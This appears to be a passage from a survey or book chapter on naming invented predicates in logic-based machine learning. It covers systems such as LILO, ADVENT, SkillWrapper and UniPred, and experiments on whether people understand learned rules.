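A term's definition shows how it is computed, but how it is used can be a better guide to its purpose. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) learns to write short programs for tasks described in plain English. It turns recurring pieces of code into functions with placeholder names, much as refactoring does with repeated conditions. It then gives a language model each function's code and solved tasks that use the function, and the model writes a name and a description.

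One function, `fn_42`, matches any of the letters a, e, i, o and u. A task that uses it is to replace vowels with another letter, so the prompt already contains the word "vowel", and the model named the function `vowel_regex`. Such names then help the model interpret other functions. For example, one contains `not vowel_regex`, from which the model could infer that it deals with consonants.

Grand and colleagues also measured whether the names made a difference, though the reader in their test was another language model, which had to use the functions to solve new tasks. These are the average percentages of tasks solved over three runs:

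| Tasks | No learned functions | Functions with placeholder names | Functions with names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing words | 76.13 | 53.20 | 62.93 |
| Questions about scenes | 88.67 | 85.76 | 88.03 |
| Drawing | 32.13 | 21.02 | 21.02 |

On the word tasks, placeholder names lowered the average score by 22.93 percentage points. Grand and colleagues report a drop of 30.60 points, which is the difference between the best runs. Replacing the placeholders with names and descriptions recovered 9.73 points of the average drop. Doing the same on the scene tasks added 2.27 points, far less than the variation between runs, and on the drawing tasks it added nothing. In all three cases the model did best without any learned functions. The complete version of LILO, which also searches systematically through possible programs, beat the model working alone, but the published comparison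 doesn't include that version without names, so it can't show how much the names contributed.

Poor documentation may explain why the drawing tasks gained nothing. The model named two polygon-drawing functions after moving and rotating in a loop, which describes the code but not the result. It also documents the functions one after another and can carry a statement over to a function where it is false. For example, one description mentions a doubling length, although the length in that function is constant.

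### Asking a model that sees the instances

To name a hidden predicate, a model has to work from the objects that the predicate covers. γILP, the system that *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* applies to pictures of coloured shapes, takes this approach. A neural network turns each shape into a list of numbers, and the system sorts similar shapes into groups. Each variable in a rule then stands for one group. The rule `positive :- p1(V,R)` accepts a picture if it contains a shape from group V and a shape from group R, which is all that `p1` means at this stage.

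To find a meaning for a predicate, the researchers show a model the shapes in their sample of 20 that belong to the rule's variables. They ask what relation holds between the two ordered sets of images if the predicate has two arguments, or what property the images share if it has one. They then merge similar answers into a more general rule.

This worked well for two of the three kinds of picture. When a positive picture had to contain something red, γILP produced one predicate for red squares and another for red circles and triangles, and the merged rule accepted any red shape. When a positive picture had to contain a triangle, the model identified all the shapes as triangles. Both final rules were correct for every picture.

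In the third task, a positive picture contains two pairs of matching shapes, one pair in a single colour and the other in two colours. The model described `p1` as two triangles of different colours and `p2` as two circles of different colours, and the researchers merged these into "same shape and different colour". The merged rule accepts all the positive pictures, but it also accepts a picture with a red triangle, a blue triangle, a circle and a square, which has only one pair. The best of ten runs classified 75% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 100% on the other two tasks. The model had described the shapes accurately, but the rule covered only half the pattern, and a reader could not tell this from a fluent name.

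The merged description can change what the program predicts, which renaming `inv1` cannot do. The two original predicates covered triangles and circles, and the merged one also covers squares.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and report that the answers had the same meaning, but the answers about the triangles differed slightly. GPT-5 answered that the shapes were all triangles, Gemini that they were all isosceles, and o3 added that they pointed upwards. All these descriptions may fit the sample, and they differ only for shapes that it doesn't contain, such as a triangle with three unequal sides. The prompt also contains no shapes that the predicate excludes, so it doesn't show where the concept ends.

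### Coining a new word

Some predicates have no good name in any existing vocabulary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should expect this with AI systems, because machines and people divide up the world differently, and should coin new words. One of their reasons is that familiar words encourage people to see what they hope to see. For example, OpenAI researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would mark the word "sentiment" with an M for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

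The same device would suit `inv_pred253`, the predicate for "close" that NeSy-π learned, which excludes objects very near each other. Naming it `close_m` instead of `close` would give readers a reason to look at the definition rather than assume the ordinary meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words may always be able to replace a new word, but they consider such descriptions too cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words like "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that better models will come to share human concepts, since a system that outperforms people may have concepts that people lack. They cite a study in which researchers found such concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

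The objection has more force for logical rules than for neural networks. The rules that define a predicate describe it completely, and a reader can consult them. The predicate also already has a new word as its name, `inv1`. A better-sounding word would be easier to remember, but the reader would still have to learn its meaning, and a program with 20 coined words would be as hard to start reading as one with 20 placeholders. Coining a word seems worthwhile mainly for a predicate that appears in many rules and for which every familiar word is misleading.

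In most of their experiments, Hewitt and colleagues work in the opposite direction, teaching a human concept to a model. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent that word, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses it. In one test, the model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

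Only one experiment tried to learn a concept from the model, by training a new word for what Gemma itself considers a good response. Prompts then asked for "extremely good" or "extremely not good" answers, with the new word in place of "good". Gemma gave the first group of responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and the second 3.2. In one example, the model gave an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for a "good" answer and refused to give the recipe when asked for the opposite. These results suggest that the word affects the model's behaviour, but they give little reason to think that people now understand what it means.

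A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked models to explain such words. One word stood for incorrect answers, and the model's explanation mentioned "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". That sounds right but leaves out complete, coherent answers that are false. The paper therefore tests an explanation by putting it in the prompt and measuring whether it has the intended effect, a method it calls plug-in evaluation. Some explanations contained words that seem unrelated to a human reader but led to similar behaviour in the model, so an explanation can pass this test and still be useless to people.

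### Checking a name

Naming a predicate means claiming that it is true of exactly the cases people would apply the word to. Anyone can test that claim, whether the name came from an expert or a model. It helps to first write the name as a sentence with a place for each argument, such as "X is a divisor of Y".

The main test of a name compares the cases it describes with the cases the predicate covers. The test uses cases that played no part in choosing the name, including some for which the predicate is true and some for which it is false. Someone who knows the subject but has not seen the rule judges whether the name, read as a sentence, is true of each case. The name is too narrow if the sentence is false where the predicate holds, and too broad if the sentence is true where the predicate does not hold.

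Testing a name requires both cases where the predicate holds and cases where it doesn't. In the family from the grandparent example, `inv1` holds of six parent-child pairs. "Ancestor" is true of all six, so testing only those pairs would not reveal that the name is wrong. The error appears in pairs that `inv1` excludes, such as Jake and Ted, because Jake is Ted's grandfather and therefore his ancestor.

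Sample size also matters. If the name is wrong for a share q of the cases in a group, a random sample of n cases misses the error with probability (1−q)ⁿ. With 20 cases, as in γILP, an error that affects one case in ten goes unnoticed about 12% of the time, and one that affects one case in twenty goes unnoticed about 36% of the time. Reducing the 36% to 5% takes a sample of 59 cases.

Argument order needs a separate check. One can choose a pair for which the predicate holds in only one direction and read the name as a sentence, with the arguments in the program's order. If the program accepts `l(3,12)` and rejects `l(12,3)`, then "3 is a divisor of 12" fits and "3 is divisible by 12" doesn't. The pair 3 and 3 can't distinguish them, because both sentences are true of it. A name such as `divisor_of` or `divisible_by` also shows the intended order more clearly than `divisor` or `divisible`.

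The last set of rules in the study by Gentili and colleagues, which Popper had learned, shows why it pays to choose some cases deliberately:

```
inv1(A,B) :- road(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- one_way(A,B).
reachable(A,B) :- inv1(A,B).
reachable(A,B) :- reachable(C,B), inv1(A,C).
```

Two models gave `inv1` the name `is_connected`, and the researchers accepted it. But suppose the only streets are a one-way street from a to b and another from b to c. Many people would call a and c connected because a driver can get from a to c, but that relation is `reachable`, and `inv1` does not hold from a to c. They might also call b and a connected, although `inv1` holds only from a to b. GPT-5's suggestion, `direct_connection`, prevents the first misreading but not the second. A name like `one_step_to` would prevent both.

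A name can survive all this and still be wrong. The easiest rule in the study was this one, for which the researchers accepted the answers of all seven models:

```
p(A,B) :- author(A,C), author(B,C),
          researcher(A), researcher(B), paper(C).
```

The rule doesn't require A and B to be different people, so the original name, `coauthors`, doesn't quite fit, although it looks obviously right. If Carla has written only one paper, and wrote it alone, `p(carla,carla)` is true. If somebody later relies on the name and adds the rule `collaborates(A) :- p(A,B)`, the program will wrongly conclude that Carla collaborates.

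A random sample of pairs may not include one that pairs a person with themselves. Among 1,000 researchers, only 1,000 of the million ordered pairs do, so 20 random pairs have about a 2% chance of including one. Sampling only from pairs for which `p` holds works much better. If each researcher has nine coauthors, one in ten of those pairs is a person with themselves, and 20 pairs have an 88% chance of including one. Testing `p` with the same individual in both places finds the error immediately.

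If the word has a definition that a program can run, the program can also list the disagreements itself. Here `\=` means "is different from":

```
coauthor(A,B) :- author(A,C), author(B,C), A \= B.
mismatch(A,B) :- p(A,B), not coauthor(A,B).
mismatch(A,B) :- coauthor(A,B), not p(A,B).
```

The first `mismatch` rule finds Carla. The second finds people who wrote a book together but no paper, and pairs in which one author is not a researcher. The name `coauthors` is therefore too narrow in one respect and too broad in two others. Both model and human judges scored `coauthorsWithCommonPaper` higher, perhaps because it at least excludes people who wrote only a book together.

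Whoever finds such a mismatch can change the name or the rule. Adding `A \= B` to the rule would exclude Carla, but it would also change what the program predicts, so the program would need retesting on its examples. If the rule has to stay as it is, they can add a comment next to the name, such as "also true of any researcher with a paper, paired with themselves", to warn the next person who wants to use it.

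## Having a language model propose named terms during learning

When someone names an invented predicate after learning, the name has to fit a definition that the learner chose for other reasons, such as keeping the program short. In several recent systems, a language model instead proposes a name and a definition together, based on the examples, and a logic engine or a planner then tests whether the new term helps. If this works, the learned rules contain no placeholder names like `inv1` whose meaning readers would have to guess.

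### How ADVENT invents a term

Yu and colleagues built ADVENT around Aleph, an older rule learner that cannot invent predicates itself. They tested whether it could learn nine categories of five-card poker hand in ascending order, from one pair to a royal flush. To keep the language model from drawing on the rules of poker, they disguised the hands as trains. Each card became a car, with its suit as the car's shape and its rank as a load number, and each category became a direction of travel. When they asked the model what the data described, it consistently identified a classic puzzle about trains. With neutral labels such as X1 and X2, it immediately identified the data as poker.

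The given vocabulary has three predicates, which link a hand to its cards, a card to its suit, and a card to its rank. (Yu and colleagues print their rules in poker terms, and the examples here do the same.) ADVENT first checks whether this vocabulary is sufficient. It samples 10% of the examples and uses 1% of the positive ones in the sample as starting points. With 1,000 positive examples, the sample would include 100 of them, and one of those would be a starting point. Aleph looks for a rule that covers a starting point and at least one other positive example. The rule may require two cards to share a rank, but it can't mention a particular rank. If Aleph can only restate the starting points, ADVENT treats this as a sign that a term is missing.

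One pair fails the check, although a rule for it looks easy to write:

```
one_pair(H) :- exist_card(H,C1), exist_card(H,C2),
               rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).
```

Nothing prevents C1 and C2 from being the same card, so this rule accepts every hand.

ADVENT then gives the language model a description of the vocabulary, five positive and two negative examples, and a list of terms ADVENT has stored from earlier tasks. The model proposes one or more predicates, each with a name, the number and types of its arguments, and a definition in Prolog, the usual programming language for logical rules. Prolog loads the definition and reports any errors, such as an undefined predicate. It then runs the definition on a sample of positive and negative examples, and the model receives the two sets of results side by side. The results are true or false for each hand if the predicate has one argument,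 or the values that satisfy the predicate if it has more.

In one run on one pair, the model first proposed a predicate for cards that share a suit. The results showed that some negative hands satisfied it too. The model then proposed a predicate that lists the suit and rank of each card, which made the repeated ranks in the positive hands easy to see. The published solution is:

```
has_duplicate_rank(H) :- exist_card(H,C1), exist_card(H,C2),
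                         C1 \= C2, rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).
one_pair(H) :- has_duplicate_rank(H).
```

The model wrote the first rule and Aleph wrote the second. ADVENT allows at most three rounds of proposals and then checks the vocabulary again. If this check also fails, the attempt counts as a failure. Otherwise Aleph learns the final rule, which may now mention particular ranks and suits. ADVENT stores the learned rule and any new predicates that contributed to it so later tasks can use them.

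A straight, five ranks in a row, shows how the model and Aleph can complement each other. The model defined predicates for the lowest and highest rank in a hand and combined them with the stored term:

```
has_consecutive_ranks(H) :- min_rank(H,Min), max_rank(H,Max),
                            Max =:= Min + 4, not has_duplicate_rank(H).
```

An ace has rank 1 in the data, so this definition misses the straight from 10 to ace. Aleph covered that case by adding a rule that lists the five ranks.

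### What the success rates show

Yu and colleagues ran ADVENT five times on each of nine categories with each of seven language models, giving 45 trials per model. A trial succeeded only if the system learned the correct rule.

| Setting | Success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, cards in any order | 0 of 9 categories |
| Aleph alone, cards in fixed positions | 6 of 9 categories |
| Model proposes terms, no checking | 58% of trials |
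| Model criticises its own proposals | 73% |
| Prolog tests the proposals (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without stored terms | 67% |

All the settings with a language model used cards in any order, where Aleph alone solved nothing. This baseline is weak because Aleph had no way to state that two cards are different. Unfolding `has_duplicate_rank` gives a rule for one pair that differs from the faulty one above only in the condition `C1 \= C2`, which means that the cards are different, so Aleph lacked this condition rather than the concept of a duplicate. The language model wrote its definitions in Prolog, so it could use `\=`, arithmetic and negation. A fairer comparison would also give these to Aleph. Fixed positions solve part of the problem, since the first and second card are always different cards, but Aleph then needs ten rules for one pair, one for each pair of positions.

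Testing with Prolog clearly helped compared with no checking. The success rate of MiMo-V2-Omni, the model that gained most, rose from 31% to 93%. The advantage over self-criticism is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap (76% to 84% for Prolog, 68% to 78% for self-criticism) and two of the seven models did no better with Prolog. But self-criticism lowered QwQ-32B's success rate from 62% to 49%.

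The stored terms helped most with categories that combine earlier ones. They raised the success rate from 63% to 94% for a straight flush (a straight in a single suit) and from 34% to 63% for a royal flush (10 to ace in a single suit). For an ordinary flush, five cards of one suit, the rate fell from 100% to 91%. Yu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant terms distracted the models, but the fall could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 35 trials and the difference is only three. The two settings differ by two trials even for one pair, the first category, when the store should still be empty.

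### Has anyone read the rules?

Yu and colleagues describe ADVENT's rules as human-interpretable and call the one for a straight flush "immediately comprehensible". They did not ask anyone to read the rules. Their experiments measure only whether the system learned the correct rules.

The model's terms were about trains, and the researchers translated them into poker terms for the paper. Someone reading the original output would find a rule about trains whose cars have the same load number, and would have to work out why such trains go in a particular direction.

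The rules can mislead even in translation. The negative examples for each category come only from lower-ranked hands, so those for one pair have no repeated rank. The rule for `one_pair` therefore also accepts two pairs, three of a kind, a full house and four of a kind. Of the 1,281,072 possible hands with a repeated rank, 182,832, or about one in seven, belong to a higher category. The invented name, `has_duplicate_rank`, is accurate, but `one_pair`, which came with the data, is misleading because the rule doesn't define one pair. The rule still gives correct answers if a program checks the higher categories first.

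`has_consecutive_ranks` has a different problem, which is that it excludes the ranks from 10 to ace, although poker players would call them consecutive. ADVENT's rule for a straight flush combines this predicate with one for hands in a single suit, and it correctly excludes royal flushes only because of this omission. If somebody "corrected" the predicate to match its name, the rule would accept royal flushes. ADVENT's tests would not reveal the change, because the negative examples for a straight flush include no royal flushes.

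### Predicates that a robot applies to pictures

A robot that plans its actions needs to know what each skill requires and what it changes. For example, the robot can pick up a cup only if its gripper is empty, and afterwards the gripper is no longer empty. If the robot starts with only camera images, something has to decide from each image whether `gripper_empty` holds, because the predicate can't be defined the way `has_duplicate_rank` is.

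In *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), a robot starts without any predicates. It tries out its skills, taking a picture before and after each attempt and recording whether the attempt succeeded. The system asks for a new predicate only when the existing ones can't explain what happened, either because they predict success for two attempts with the same skill and one of them failed, or because a success and a failure appear to have had the same effects.

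Suppose a robot picks up a piece of lettuce successfully but fails when a bun is on top of it. GPT-5 receives pictures of both attempts and proposes one predicate with a short description. In a simulated kitchen, it proposed `top_surface_clear`, which holds if nothing is resting on the object. The system then recomputes the skills' requirements and effects with the new predicate. It keeps the predicate if these explain enough of all the recorded attempts, not just the two that prompted it.

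With this method the robot solved 74% of the easy kitchen problems and 40% of the hard ones, compared with 81% and 58% using predicates and rules written by an expert. When the researchers instead showed GPT-5 all the pictures and asked for predicates in batches, the robot solved 23% and 2%. GPT-5 kept adding unnecessary predicates, and the rules filled up with redundant conditions.

SkillWrapper determines whether a predicate holds by giving GPT-5 the picture, the objects and the descriptions, instead of training a classifier. Yang and colleagues checked the answers by hand for two real robots and found average accuracies of 86.7% and 98.5%. In the experiment with the lower average, GPT-5 always judged four predicates correctly but judged the other two, `holding` and `gripper_empty`, correctly only 60% of the time. The mistakes all involved a sponge, possibly because its colour was too similar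 to the background. These two predicates caused every planning failure in that experiment.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, do train classifiers. In their system, UniPred, a language model proposes a predicate and states how each of the robot's actions affects it. `HandEmpty`, for instance, becomes false when the robot picks up a toy, becomes true when it puts the toy in a box, and stays the same when it pushes the box. A neural network then learns to recognise the predicate from demonstrations, which carry no labels for it. If t is 1 for an action that makes the predicate true and −1 for one that makes it false, the network's targets are:

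```
before the action:  (1 − t) / 2
after the action:   (1 + t) / 2
```

So for picking up a toy, `HandEmpty` should be 1 before and 0 after. Where an action has no effect on a predicate, training penalises the network only if its output changes. A network that can't meet these requirements gets a poor score, which goes back to the language model as a hint that the proposed effects are wrong. The system later selects the predicates most useful for planning.

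Wang and colleagues tested this on photographs of a cluttered table, with 20 demonstrations for learning. UniPred found a workable plan for 92% of new table-cleaning tasks. They compared it with Pix2Pred, an earlier system in which, as in SkillWrapper, a language model that can process images judges whether each predicate holds. Pix2Pred never proposed `HandEmpty`. Even when the researchers supplied all the right predicates, it succeeded on only 33% of the new tasks, because it often misjudged which predicates held.

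### Whether a classifier can drift from its name

In UniPred, a predicate's name can differ from what its network detects, because the name plays no part in training. The network's answers have to change at the right moments, so it can learn any visible feature that changes at those moments. For example, `InBox` should become true when the robot puts a toy in the box, but at that moment the box may also start to hide part of the toy from the camera. A network that had learned to detect partly hidden toys could pass every test on the demonstrations and then report that a toy behind the box was inside it. This confusion is realistic, since Pix2Pred sometimes mistook an object blocked by a box for one inside it.

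Objects that never move in the demonstrations are another weak point. Training only requires the network's output for such an object to stay the same, so "always in the box" and "never in the box" fit equally well. Which one the network outputs depends on how it generalises from the objects that did move.

A UniPred predicate is therefore a hidden predicate, and its name is a guess. Wang and colleagues write the condition for wiping the table (no toy is left on it) in two ways, once with `OnTable` and once with `P_toy_table_0`, a placeholder that gives only the types of the two arguments.

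Comparing the classifier's answers with the ordinary meaning of the word on new cases can reveal drift. Wang and colleagues did this for two predicates, using 100 photographs of unfamiliar objects and backgrounds for each, with the predicate true in half of them. The original classifiers performed poorly on these photographs, especially the one for `HandEmpty`. Training on a set 20 times as large, made by altering the original images, raised accuracy to 97% for `InBox` and 88% for `HandEmpty`. A planner that relies on `HandEmpty` in a new room would therefore still get a wrong answer for about one picture in eight.

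SkillWrapper avoids this kind of drift because GPT-5 classifies each picture using the description. Replacing the model can still change a predicate's extension. On five pictures from the sponge experiment, GPT-5 was right about `holding` 60% of the time and about `plate_is_dirty` every time, while Qwen3-VL scored 80% on both. The rules would read the same with either model but apply to different situations.

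### A verified definition and an apt name

Testing rules against examples can't reveal a bad name, even when the model proposes the name along with the definition. The rules would give the same results in Prolog if the model had used the name `has_matching_suits` instead of `has_duplicate_rank`, so the name needs the same separate checks as one added after learning.

A name will plausibly match its definition in most cases, because the model writes the two together. The names may also affect learning, since ADVENT's model reads the stored names and definitions when it selects what to reuse, and misleading names may make it choose badly. The experiments don't establish either point. Removing the store lowered ADVENT's success rate, but this took away the definitions along with the names. Keeping the store and replacing each name with a placeholder would show how much the names matter.

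Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test by removing the names of the robot's actions and of the known predicates from the language model's prompt. Success on new tasks hardly changed, at 91.9% instead of 92.3%, but learning took about 310 minutes instead of 95. An earlier system that searches without a language model took 351 minutes. Since the finished rules worked about as well without good names, a high success rate is not evidence that the names are apt.

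The reply is stronger for SkillWrapper, because its test of a predicate depends on the description. If GPT-5 had described `top_surface_clear` as "the object is green", it would have judged the pictures by colour, and the predicate would have failed to explain why some attempts succeeded. A predicate that passes the test therefore has a description that works, at least as GPT-5 understands it.

The rules use each predicate's short name, which can imply more than the predicate tests. SkillWrapper's `cooked` holds if the food looks browned or has grill marks and isn't pink. The expert who wrote predicates for the same kitchen described `is_cooked` as cooked and ready to eat or to prepare further. A burger that is brown outside and raw inside satisfies the first description but not the second. Yang and colleagues told GPT-5 to propose only predicates that it could judge by sight, so similar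 gaps are likely wherever a word means more than a camera can show.

Apt names also don't guarantee that a rule describes a real regularity. In one experiment, a two-armed robot learned a rule that it can spread peanut butter on bread only while its left gripper is holding the jar. Every word in the rule is familiar and accurate, but spreading doesn't require holding the jar, and the expert's version of the rule doesn't mention it. The learner keeps any condition that was true in every successful attempt, and the robot was holding the jar each time because it had no way to put it down after picking it up. Readers who know about sandwiches will notice the mistake, but they might accept a similar one about an unfamiliar subject because it sounds sensible.

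Reuse is better evidence that a term marks something real, because a term that also works in tasks it wasn't invented for is less likely to be an accident of the first examples. ADVENT reused `has_duplicate_rank` for straights, but this is weak evidence because the people who devised poker built its categories from a few shared ideas, such as equal ranks and equal suits. Yu and colleagues list the restriction to poker among ADVENT's limitations.

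### Concepts that have no word yet

A language model is trained on what people have written, so it may be more likely to propose concepts that people have already named. That would help readers, because most of the terms would be familiar. It would be a disadvantage if the best rule needed a concept that nobody has named, like "mother, or mother's father".

SkillWrapper builds this preference into its instructions, which tell GPT-5 to avoid concepts such as the robot's reach on the grounds that common sense doesn't define them. But reach can determine whether a robot is able to pick up an object. In that case, GPT-5 would have to find a visible substitute for reach or leave the difference between success and failure unexplained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in UniPred, whose predicates depend on human demonstrations and on models trained on human material. They leave the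 discovery of less intuitive concepts to future work.

An invented predicate that is easy to express in English can still fill a gap that people have overlooked. The simulated kitchen came with eight predicates, which its designers intended to describe every possible state. They had not noticed that the planner also needed `top_surface_clear`, which means that an object has nothing on top of it. Using only the eight predicates, the robot solved 22% of the hard problems, compared with 40% for SkillWrapper. The robot also planned to take objects from the bottom of a stack, so it recognised only 42% of the impossible tasks as impossible, whereas SkillWrapper recognised all of them.

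A language model can also propose several names for one concept. For the robot with two arms, GPT-5 proposed both `InLeftGripper` and `HeldByRobot` for the jar. Only the left arm can pick up the jar, so the two are always true or false together, and the learned rules list both. GPT-5 also proposed both `Closed` and `LidOff`, which are opposites. Yang and colleagues note that SkillWrapper doesn't filter out synonyms or antonyms. A reader would wonder whether `inv1` and `inv2` were the same, but different English names suggest different conditions.

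None of the three studies tested directly whether models avoid concepts without a name. Poker players had already named all nine of ADVENT's categories, and the disguise hid the game but not the ordinary ideas of "same" and "consecutive" that its rules need. A direct test would use made-up categories, half depending on a relation with an everyday name and half on an equally short relation without one, and compare how often the model found each kind. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes the wider problem of how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. It traces the problem back to AM and EURISKO, programs from the 1970s and 1980s that generated concepts and conjectures, and still counts it as unsolved.

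## Testing whether people understand the rules

Researchers can test whether people understand a program by showing it to them and then asking about cases they haven't seen. A system's success rate does not measure this understanding, and neither do other people's opinions of the predicate names. The 14 judges who scored suggested names for Gentili and colleagues, for example, did not have to use the rules.

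### What to measure

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria for learning programs. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, as every rule learner does. The ultra-strong criterion adds that the program must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who only study the data. A program whose rules are full of placeholders can meet the strong criterion but fail the ultra-strong one.

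Testing the ultra-strong criterion requires a measure of understanding. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, based their measure on the reading tests that schoolchildren take. Muggleton and colleagues illustrate such a test with the three-rule grandparent program, using `p` for the target and `p1` for the invented predicate. The reader gets the program and two facts, `father(john,mary)` and `mother(mary,harry)`, and must decide whether `p(john,harry)` holds. It does, because John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother.

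The main measure is the comprehension score, the average accuracy with which people classify randomly drawn new cases after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again. Inspection time is how long they study the program before using it. Correct naming is the share of people who give a predicate its ordinary name, such as "parent" for `p1`, and naming time is how long they study the program before naming the predicate. The researchers expected long times to indicate poor understanding, which would be useful because time is easy to record.

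Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, use a similar definition: one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it. They point out that this mostly measures whether people can follow the rules as written. Anyone can apply a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, even though it doesn't fit anything they know about the weather. In their view, asking for names goes further, because readers must connect the rule to what they already know.

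They also warn against assuming that people find short rules more convincing. In their experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments, mostly about which of two learned rules was more plausible. Participants did not generally prefer the shorter rule, and in two of the four subject areas they slightly preferred the longer one. This doesn't show that they understood longer rules better, since people can find a rule convincing and still misapply it.

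### Family relations with and without "parent"

Schmid and colleagues used the measures in an experiment on predicate invention. Muggleton and colleagues later reported it again as the first of two experiments. The participants were cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had taken at least one Prolog course. Of the 87 who started, three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six who answered "don't know" to more than half the questions, leaving 78.

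Each student worked through four programs, in the order grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The target was always called `p`. The researchers varied three things:

- Half the students saw the public names `father` and `mother`, and the others saw `q1` and `q2`, with two-letter codes for the people.
- Each student saw two of the four programs with an invented predicate, `p1`, for "parent", and two without it.
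- Some students had to name the predicates before they answered the questions, and others afterwards.

For each program, students answered five questions about whether `p` held of a given pair, and two about which people satisfied it. These are the average scores out of seven, grouped by whether students named the target correctly:

| Target | Correct name | Incorrect name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
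| grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

On all four targets, students who gave the right name scored significantly higher than those who gave a wrong one (p < 0.001 for each). The gap was widest for "ancestor", where students who gave a wrong name did hardly better than chance. Random guessing gets an average of three of the seven questions right, since the first five have two options each and the last two have four.

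Public names raised scores on all four targets, but the effect was statistically significant only for "grandfather" (p = 0.03) and marginal for "great-grandparent" (p = 0.069). These names belong to the given vocabulary. The invented predicate was called `p1` in every version, so the experiment didn't test whether naming it `parent` would have helped.

The invented predicate did not help in general. The closest it came was a marginal result (p = 0.09) for "great-grandparent", where it shortens the program most, and only among students who saw private names and named the predicates after answering. If the groups were equal in size, this compares two groups of about ten students. With four combinations of names and instructions, there is about a one in six chance that at least one would favour the predicate this strongly even if it made no difference. Schmid and colleagues write in their introduction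 that comprehension is better the more a new predicate shortens the description, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

The results for "grandfather" are doubtful for another reason. As unfolding showed, the printed program with `p1` defines a father's parents instead of a grandfather, and both papers print it that way. If students saw it in that form, the intended name was wrong for about half of the students. This could help explain why only 28 students gave that name, compared with 50 for "grandparent". Lack of practice may also have contributed, because "grandfather" came first.

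The order of the programs affects "ancestor" too. It always came last, so students may have been tired, as Schmid and colleagues acknowledge. It was also the only target on which students scored highest with private names and without `p1`. The researchers planned another experiment with different orders to check whether this was an accident.

Students who took less time tended to score higher, but the correlation was moderate (−0.38), so time accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores. Correct names also took less time to find than incorrect ones for every target except "ancestor", but the differences were significant only under some conditions. A slow answer is therefore weak evidence that a rule is obscure. Muggleton and colleagues still suggest that if someone can't quickly name a predicate, the system could show examples, for instance by highlighting pairs in the family tree for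 which it is true.

The experiment also departs from the definition of comprehension in two ways. Students saw the program again on the page with the first question, so they could look up rules that the definition requires them to remember. The researchers chose the questions instead of drawing cases at random. In the printed questionnaire for "grandparent", the correct answer to four of the five yes-or-no questions is "true", and the correct answer to both remaining questions is the option that lists two people. Someone who always ticked "true" and the longest list would get six out of seven without reading the rules.

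A reader who wrongly thinks `p` means "ancestor" still gets all seven questions right, because none is about a parent or a great-grandparent. A reader who thinks it means "grandfather" gets five right, because they deny that Mary is Jo's grandparent and leave Alice out of Bob's grandparents. "Grandfather" was a common wrong name for this target, and students who gave wrong names scored 5.04 on average, so a score of five may reflect one consistent misreading.

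Random cases would not solve this. The family tree has 17 people and therefore 289 ordered pairs, of which only 16 are a grandparent and grandchild. On a random sample, a reader who always answered "false" would be right about 94% of the time.

### Whether finding a name improves understanding

The students who named a target correctly understood it better by this measure, but the name may not be the reason. A student who is good at logic will probably both answer more questions correctly and find the right name. Answering the questions can also help a student find the name, because working out that Bill is a grandparent of Bob gives the student an example to think about. Some students named the predicates only after answering. Muggleton and colleagues accept that success on the questions may have led to the names.

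The researchers expected students who had to think of a name first to score higher, because a reader who knows that `p` means "grandparent" can use that concept instead of working through the rules. The instruction made no general difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that names help, because students told to find a name may not find the right one, and students in the other group may have thought of names without being told to.

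In an earlier trial, 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, all with a strong background in logic, took the test on paper. About a third made notes, and some of the notes showed that the students had named the predicates before answering, although the instructions were to name them afterwards. Thirteen of the 16 answered every question correctly, so the researchers could learn little about what makes a program hard for such readers.

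A wrong name could cause mistakes. Students who misnamed "ancestor" often chose something too general, such as "related". If Bill is related to Bob, then Bob is related to Bill, so someone relying on that word would accept both orders, but only one order can be right for "ancestor". To find out how much names matter, researchers would have to supply the names and randomly assign them to participants.

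### Teaching people a rule they could not find

In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 other students from Osnabrück. They disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry. People became substances with names like `ab`, `father` and `mother` became the reactions `q1` and `q2`, and students had to work out when a reaction is exothermic (gives off heat).

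One group of 22 first saw only examples and tried to find the rule. Thirteen wrote something down, and the researchers left the one student who got it right out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of seven on the questions. They then saw the rules that Metagol had learned, took an equivalent test and averaged 5.24. The second group of 21 did an unrelated task first, then saw the rules and averaged 4.33. The two groups' scores after seeing the rules did not differ significantly (p = 0.119).

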